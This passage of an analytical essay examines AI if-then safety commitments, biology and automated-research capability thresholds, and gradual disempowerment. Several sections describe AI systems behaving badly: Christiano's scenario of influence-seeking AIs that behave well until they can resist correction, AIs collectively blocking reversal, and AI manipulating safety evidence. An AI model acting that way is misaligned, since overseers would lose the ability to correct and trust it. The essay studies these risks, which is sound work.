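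Resilience also needs warning time, since someone has to build the screening before the ability spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor think publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, and they doubt that the US government is good at this kind of work. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, which is much of the purpose of a capability threshold. So their alternative also depends on the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

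### Estimates of existential risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the way people argue for restrictions. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability only with records of similar events (as insurers do), a reliable physical model (as astronomers do for asteroids), or personal judgement. In their view, forecasters of extinction by AI have only personal judgement, which varies enormously, because nothing similar has ever happened and nobody has a reliable model of it.

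Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because a habit of exaggerating very small risks is almost impossible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence that the first was better.

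Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and that people who want to restrict AI development must justify their estimates. One reader replied that, given the same uncertainty, policies should also help if the risk is high. The forecasting argument can't settle this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because they believe a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

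If-then commitments reduce the problem because developers test the model instead of estimating the chance of doom. But someone still has to decide which dangers deserve a threshold, how high to set it and what to do when a test is unclear, and those decisions depend partly on how likely the danger seems. Campos criticised RSPs for leaving out numerical estimates of risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust such estimates if developers included them.

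Their argument has less force against a threshold for biological weapons than against one for AI takeover. They call a risk "speculative" if it might turn out to be zero and further research could settle the matter. They put catastrophic misalignment in that category, but they don't doubt that bioterrorism is possible.

### What the 2025 precaution cost

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky answered sceptics by saying that they might expect a commitment to amount to "little beyond running evaluations". Anthropic's experience in 2025 tested that expectation.

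The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be safely below this threshold but expected later models to come close, so it began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards. The next major model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons.

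None of this proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said it was still trying to find out. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic noted in a shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, that its policy required the safeguards for any model until the company had ruled out the need for them.

This rule changes what a sceptic has agreed to. A sceptic who is right never has to accept safeguards that apply only after someone demonstrates a danger. But if safeguards apply until someone rules the danger out, the sceptic has to accept them whenever the tests are too weak to clear the model, even if it is harmless. The burden on a sceptic then depends as much on the quality of the tests as on the size of the risk.

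Anthropic's safeguards went well beyond testing. The company trained separate language models, called classifiers, to read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, hired firms to watch criminal forums for such methods, and set up a process for exempting trusted researchers.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, which makes it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed. For example, if the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them.

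Users paid too, because the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions. They also add what Anthropic called a moderate amount of computation.

Karnofsky (2026) described the work inside Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, after he had joined the company and led the rewriting of its policy. Staff in many departments had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints, judge exemption requests and make sure partners who sold access to Claude ran the same protections. He thought Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like its RSP. But he was "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth the effort, and he worried that the focus on protecting weights had drawn attention away from ordinary security.

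So the promise of "little beyond running evaluations" did not hold. Nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He used the term "grey zone" for cases where a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, and thought this zone could be vast. The original argument for neutrality worked best for models clearly above or below the threshold. In the grey zone, a sceptic may have to maintain safeguards for years without anyone showing that the danger is real.

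The burden was still modest compared with a pause. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards already running, and the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's preparation also fits Karnofsky's hope that commitments would make companies start work early.

But this commitment was easy for Anthropic to make, because it doesn't publish its models' weights. A developer that publishes weights would have to withhold them for any model past the threshold, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. That could mean giving up its business model. Narayanan and Kapoor think withholding weights would also make society less safe, by concentrating power and denying defenders the best tools. They doubt that compromise can work, because restricting access might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks they worry about.

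### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

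The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers can't explain the results. The staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
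| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

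The trial gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Models that beat experts on written biology tests did not make novices competent in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because skills such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching. Biologists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated AI's effect, expecting 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of the internet group.

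But the trial could not show that the models were safe. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Anthropic's rule required a convincing case that a model was far below the threshold, but even an eight-week experiment with 153 people could easily miss a substantial effect.

The results are too uncertain to place clearly above or below Karnofsky's example threshold. He suggested that a model was dangerous if it gave a novice with six months and $50,000 roughly a 10 percent chance of success. The AI group's rate of 5.2 percent is below that. However, the researchers' statistical model allowed for the possibility that AI made completing the core tasks up to 2.35 times as likely. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 percent, this would give about 15 percent, above Karnofsky's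 figure.

The conditions were different, too. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, while six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. But they didn't have to acquire the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, which would all make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

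The result counts against the strongest claims about novices. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial does not refute that conclusion, because a model may give correct guidance that a novice can't carry out. But it shows why good answers are weak evidence of a practical threat.

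There is now a little evidence that people are trying to misuse AI in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in 2025 that researchers knew remarkably little about how people with harmful aims use AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company had disrupted since December 2025. According to a news story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, this included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, and a request for help in making a virus more harmful. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic selected these cases, so they show that the demand exists but not how common it is.

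### Later models and the two biology thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two weapons thresholds, one for helping novices and a higher one for helping state programmes. It then replaced them with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers known weapons and is much like the old threshold for novices. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment, describes it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model to replace the very rare expertise needed to design such a weapon.

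Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, and found that the model's information could save even experts substantial time. Eleven months earlier, the company had activated safeguards because it couldn't rule out much the same ability in Opus 4. This favours the precaution, because if Anthropic had waited until a model had probably crossed the threshold, it would have had to build those safeguards in a hurry. However, it based its judgement of Mythos Preview on the quality of the model's help, not on proof that novices could make a weapon with it.

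Anthropic nevertheless called the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview in this category "very low but not negligible". A developer can therefore believe both that a model has crossed the threshold and that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because an attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill. But Anthropic's estimate also takes the company's safeguards into account, so it can't show how much each barrier reduces the risk.

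As of August 2026, Anthropic still treated the lower threshold as crossed but not the higher one. A summary on the financial site Webull says that Anthropic rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that such conclusions depend heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The most recent new automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Tests that take many expert hours are harder to repeat each time a stronger model appears, so the grey zone may well be wider at the higher threshold.

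The August report also showed that one of the promised safeguards had partly failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic fixed the problem and said it had found no evidence of misuse. That is weak evidence that the filters were unnecessary, because people the company had hired are a poor guide to what anonymous members of the public would do.

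### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Sceptics of these policies could at first ignore them, since no company had to adopt one. That has changed because, according to Williams and Freund, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, report serious safety incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

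The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework, report on each model and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is optional, but the Act's requirements also apply to companies that don't sign.

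In a 2026 discussion of Anthropic's new policy, Karnofsky said that in all his writing on if-then commitments, he had expected them to work through government action. A sceptic deciding whether to support them in 2023 therefore had to consider the burden of the laws that might follow, as well as that of a few tests. Companies could revise or drop a voluntary policy if the danger failed to appear, but they can't drop a law, and even those that still think the danger is imaginary have to document how they would manage it.

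So far the American laws require little that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In both essays they support greater transparency, and in the first they also call for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model, and it lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a sceptical developer can choose lenient ones. The EU's code is harder to reconcile with their view, because under it companies should hold a model back on the basis of a risk assessment that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make reliably before release.

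The duties also influence which dangers companies work on. In a document about its legal obligations, Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power matter far more than any of these.

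## Gradual loss of human influence, a risk without a threshold

An if-then commitment can fail because change is so gradual that nobody can say when to act, although most critics worry that danger will arrive too suddenly. Inequality, the decline of the press and the concentration of power can all get worse for years without any test of an AI model showing that they have gone too far.

### How economies and states could stop needing people

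Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems can't run without people. We tend to overlook this because no society has ever been able to do without its members.

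In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. Less money would reach households through wages, so companies would have less reason to produce what households want. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

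Governments would also depend less on their citizens. A state that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, but a state funded by the profits of AI companies has much less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can give their citizens less attention. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and automated forces would remove that check. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies.

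The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income, for example, people keep their standard of living but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

Humans could gradually lose influence without any model crossing a dangerous threshold. Testers who examined each model separately might find that it did exactly what its users asked.

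This is an argument about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it yet. Retired people have plenty of political influence without working, although they live in states that still depend on other people's work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. The long stability of labour's share of GDP is also reassuring, but less so if AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress in AI stalled while important work still required people, they would keep some of their leverage.

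### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

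Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distrusted and too busy with their own crises to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

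An if-then commitment could help here, because safeguards at a cyberattack threshold might prevent the blackout. But the blackout is catastrophic only because society was already fragile, and another shock could have the same effect. Suppose a major blackout happens once a decade, and the chance that society fails to recover from it rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20. The risk of collapse from blackouts then rises fiftyfold, even if attackers' models are no more capable than before.

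The tipping point therefore depends on society's resilience as well as on what any model can do. A developer could test a model correctly, release it safely, and find ten years later that one of its abilities had become far more dangerous. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Central oversight of the most advanced AI would continue, to guard against decisive catastrophes. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and treats the search for early warning signs as an open problem.

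Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is even harder to monitor, because people could permanently lose their influence without society ever collapsing.

### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual takeoff and helped design RSPs, also wrote one of the best-known descriptions of a slow failure. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that AI will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true.

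At first, people notice when a measure no longer reflects what they care about, and they fix it. As society becomes more complicated, they have to delegate the fixing to AI too, and judge the results by further measures. Police forces, for example, keep complaints down by suppressing them. Investors in very profitable companies try to use the money to improve the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

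Christiano expected people to keep getting richer for a while, and well-informed people to disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. He thought there might never be "any discrete point" at which most of them agreed that something was wrong. He also expected any country that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of the essay describes a sudden failure, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. Capability thresholds and tests for misalignment are better suited to this danger, though Christiano warned that the early signs might be faint. If people quickly corrected every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

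In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why waiting for clear evidence could be fatal. He imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, nearly all of those doing anything in the world would be AIs opposed to reversing the change, and together they could prevent it.

A forecast of gradual progress is therefore not enough to justify capability thresholds. In Christiano's slow failure, developers may have years between one level of ability and the next, and no model has to jump past a safety buffer, but there is still no test result that would show when to stop. Christiano thought these problems were worse when progress was fast, so slower progress would help, but he was worried even if people had several years.

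### Karnofsky's concession

Karnofsky acknowledged this limit in the Carnegie Endowment primer, writing that if-then commitments are "not a good fit for all risks from AI". He preferred to notice and react to harms made up of many small incidents, because such harms may be too hard to anticipate.

In his later paper on thresholds, for example, Karnofsky suggested that if AI became very useful for fraud, early cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, partly with AI, before criminals could do too much damage. This is plausible because a defrauded bank soon knows it has lost money, wants to prevent further losses and has the means to do so.

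A gradual loss of influence is different in all these respects. The people who hand over decisions usually gain from doing so, at least at first, and the economy may look healthy. By the time the harm is obvious, people may have lost the power to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, warning that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice until people had already given up their authority.

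So Karnofsky was right that if-then commitments don't suit diffuse harms, but reacting to a gradual loss of human influence may not work either. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) calls for governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. This is a case for committing in advance, although governments would have to make the commitment.

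Karnofsky did try to write a threshold for one fairly diffuse harm, mass persuasion. A model would cross it by dramatically increasing how many people a campaign could persuade per dollar. Testers could randomly assign volunteers to talk to an AI or see conventional advertising, then compare how many changed their planned vote. But Karnofsky found it hard to put a figure on the damage from a manipulated election. He also thought the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model for persuasion, so that people willing to break the rules had no advantage. A developer whose model crossed this threshold might therefore still not know whether to restrict it.

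OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and removed it in April 2025, saying that many of the problems needed solutions at "a systemic or societal level". The revised framework gives a danger its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
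- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- The harm was not already possible with the tools available in 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Gradual disempowerment could meet the last of these, because it might be impossible to reverse. It fails the second, because no test of a single model closely tracks it. It also might not count as severe until very late, because people could lose most of their influence without dying in large numbers or becoming poorer.

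In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the removal. He agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but said this did not let OpenAI "off the hook". His objection has some force, because a harm that needs a wider response can still get worse each time a company releases a more persuasive model. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, although its separate framework for legal requirements covers harmful manipulation. Company frameworks commonly omit diffuse harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they tend to focus on some risks and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance.

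### What could the "if" measure?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several statistics that could help track human influence. Any of them could serve as the condition in an if-then commitment, but each could be misleading.

| Measure | What a change might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | The economy needs people less | Governments could keep it up by paying for unnecessary jobs |
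| AI's share of GDP | AI earns income that once went to people | It is hard to separate an AI's contribution from that of the person using it |
| Share of major company decisions made by AI | Managers have given up control | Managers may approve decisions they don't understand |
| Share of popular content made by AI | People have less influence on culture | A person may direct the AI closely or hardly at all |
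| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can no longer follow the law | Laws can become more complex without AI |

Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to obtain and a better guide than wages. Suppose an economy quadruples in size while labour's share falls from 60 to 30 percent. Total pay doubles, so most workers may feel things are going well, but all other income grows sevenfold. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. A threshold based on falling wages would therefore be triggered late.

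Nobody knows how far labour's share of income can fall before it becomes dangerous. If it fell to 45 percent, people might have lost a little influence or a great deal, depending on who owned the companies and how well elections worked. With biological weapons, testers can describe the event they fear and work backwards to the abilities it requires. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference point, and they list where any tipping points lie as a research question.

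The share of decisions delegated to AI is closer to what people care about, but harder to measure. Suppose a loan officer reviews and signs 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, spending less than two and a half minutes on each. The bank has delegated none of these decisions if a regulator goes by who signed them, but all of them if it goes by who did the analysis. A bank that wanted to stay below a legal limit on delegation would choose to count signatures.

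*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks more directly for disempowerment, by searching for signs of it in real conversations with AI models. Developers can monitor conversations in their own products, so they could use such a measure in a commitment. But the study distinguishes what happens to a person in a particular situation from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company run entirely by AI might have no conversations with people, so the measure would not detect it.

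Human influence could also be summarised in one number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale on which 0 means that people have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and 1 means that they have strong influence. The scale is useful shorthand, but anyone who assigns a number has to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The number also wouldn't show how influence was divided among people, so a world controlled by a few thousand owners could score well if the assessor cared only that humans were in charge. A low score wouldn't show that the loss was permanent, because permanence also depends on whether people have any realistic way to regain their influence.

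### What could the "then" require?

A developer might avoid these problems by testing for general ability instead. It could set a threshold at AI that does most paid cognitive work as well and as cheaply as people, since Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on something like that. This threshold would be hard to measure, but no harder than some existing ones.

The usual safeguards wouldn't help, because they guard against thieves and criminals, and here the harm comes from paying customers who use the model for ordinary work. Even a perfectly obedient model could displace them. To prevent this, the developer would have to stop selling a useful and legal product, and its customers would switch to any rival that didn't do the same.

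*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. No single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control, so much of the effort to manage it has to focus downstream, on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

A government could make a conditional promise too, such as to tax AI revenue more heavily and pay the money to households if labour's share of GDP fell below 50 percent. This would be an if-then commitment triggered by a social statistic instead of a capability threshold. It might be worth doing, but Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts it alone may lose ground to others. A later government could also repeal it, and would have less to fear from voters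 if it no longer needed their work or taxes.

If-then commitments are therefore not neutral about what kind of danger AI poses, even among people who expect gradual progress. They suit dangers that are discrete enough to have a threshold and slow enough for people to see coming. Someone who fears a sudden takeover and someone who fears a slow loss of influence can both support a commitment on biological weapons, but neither has much reason to expect a similar commitment to prevent the outcome they fear most. This is not an objection to using if-then commitments for weapons, unless governments start to treat dangers with thresholds as the only ones they need to manage.

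## Thresholds for automated AI research and the feedback loop

Slow harms leave people time to respond if they notice them. AI that automates AI research would shorten the time to respond to every danger, so it is the hardest test of the if-then format. Anthropic gives this loss of time as its reason for setting a threshold for such AI.

The cyberattack record of 2026 suggests how faster AI progress could leave too little time for testing. OpenAI's models took six months to go from High to possibly Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute needed five months to build a harder test network. At double the pace, the models would have made the same progress in three months, and the network would have been out of date before anyone could use it. The problem would be worse for biological tests. Hong and colleagues published their trial of novices about six months after it ended. At triple the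 pace, the newest models at publication would have been 18 months of ordinary progress ahead of those in the trial.

Developers are also trying to build this kind of AI, whereas no company wants its model to help terrorists. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. A developer that stopped at this threshold would give up something it had worked for just as it became most valuable.

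The safeguards are demanding too. Anyone who stole such a model could start their own feedback loop, so Anthropic recommends that developers protect it even from the most capable states. It also recommends controls on a company's own staff, including the chief executive. Developers also need good evidence that the model has no dangerous goals, but AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind that evidence, and Anthropic warns analysts to consider whether an AI has manipulated the evidence.

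### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic added one in version 2.0, in October 2024. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute.

The second test was met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose, or Anthropic projected it would rise, as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The average was about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000. A huge increase in spending on chips could have met the test as written, without any help from AI.

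Anthropic also had a simpler way to rule out the threshold. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company would assume that it couldn't automate research either. This test took little effort and left a wide safety margin, but it was useful only until models passed it.

In March 2025 Anthropic separated its two tests for automated AI research. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security and a written explanation of how the company had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states. This was sensible because reaching the first level could warn the company that the second was approaching.

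The first level soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To depend less on those judgements, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 assessment, it replaced the whole policy, and the new threshold no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher.

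| Date | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can replace an entry-level researcher, or two average years of growth in effective compute within one year, observed or projected |
| March 2025 | The same two tests, now as separate levels |
| February 2026 | AI that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or progress at double the rate expected without AI's help, observed or expected |
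| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

Readers pointed out that the February wording, in Anthropic's version 3.0, could mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or only doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of improvement, and added that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results. In its example, if models would ordinarily become nine times better in a year, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better.

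The April version also brought back a test of what the AI can do, but at a much higher level. The AI had to be able to replace the entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. A company would probably notice a large speed-up well before its AI could do this.

The July change is subtler. Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, so that without AI a company would progress at only half its best earlier pace, and AI then doubles that, restoring the earlier pace. The company has arguably crossed the threshold under the April wording, because it is moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but not under the July wording, because it is moving no faster than before. To cross the July threshold, AI would have to quadruple the pace.

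Anthropic's reason was that in such a case the trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is fair as far as warning time goes, because a safety buffer lasts as long as before if the overall pace hasn't changed. But the trigger now comes later, and the company in the example would be in a precarious position. If a large delivery of chips made up for the shortage of ideas, its pace could double without any improvement in its AI.

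A small wording change in July may matter as much. In April, it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but now that has to seem likely. Anthropic has defined the threshold in four substantially different ways in less than two years, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The new wording was in force when Anthropic published its Risk Report in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, the company concluded that the pace had not yet doubled but was less confident of this than before. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic has promised to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap if it crosses the threshold. These goals include ambitious security research and keeping central records of all critical AI development for other AI systems to check.

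### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI has High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement, as it does for cyberattack. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. It describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it needs to have made real progress on the much larger safeguards required at Critical.

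There is some reason to think OpenAI has reached this point. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's statement that AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. By volume, that is equivalent to giving each researcher three assistants. The ratio is weak evidence of quality, though, since an agent's day of work may be worth much less than a good engineer's.

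A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, might take four weeks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

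This promise is strict, but its trigger comes very late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could go through about six generations at the faster pace before the lagging indicator applied. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that roughly three years' worth of ordinary progress would have accumulated by then, even if the speed-up stopped at exactly fivefold. The essay also criticises OpenAI for not defining a generation, naming no test for a superhuman research scientist, and having no outside organisation test GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outsiders did test it for biological and cyber risks.

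OpenAI's definitions may change, since the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Neither definition includes a figure for the speed-up, but the company aims to run early-warning tests that flag a model before it reaches either level.

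### Which thresholds come early enough?

A threshold for automated research is most useful if a developer can cross it before progress speeds up much. Some thresholds depend on what a model can do, some on how fast research is already moving, and some on a forecast.

| Threshold | Based on | Can it come before a large speed-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: software tasks of two to eight hours | Ability | Yes |
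| Anthropic, 2024: replaces an entry-level researcher | Ability | Probably |
| OpenAI, High: like an engineer for every researcher | Ability in use | Perhaps, near the start |
| Anthropic, 2026: replaces all research staff | Ability | Unlikely |
| Google DeepMind: replaces any AI research team | Ability | Unlikely |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research scientist | Ability | Unlikely |
| Google DeepMind: substantial acceleration | Speed reached | No |
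| Anthropic, 2026: observes doubled progress | Speed reached | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold speed for several months | Speed reached | No |
| Anthropic, 2026: expects doubled progress | Forecast | Yes |

Anthropic has dropped some of the early tests of ability, and models are outgrowing the rest. Companies therefore rely mostly on abilities that arrive late, on speedups that have already happened, or on Anthropic's forecast. Measured speed is a poor trigger when the danger is speed itself, because by the time a company can show that the pace of progress has doubled, its buffers for weapons and cyberattack already last half as long.

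OpenAI's leading indicator, an AI that does research better than the best people, is supposed to give advance notice, but such an AI would probably have been speeding up research for some time before it reached that level. The critical essay proposes an earlier test based on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Developers would halt when the horizon reached two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The essay describes the two-month figure as somewhat arbitrary. The test would also be expensive, because someone would have to build and grade many tasks that each take a person two months.

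### A simple model of the loop

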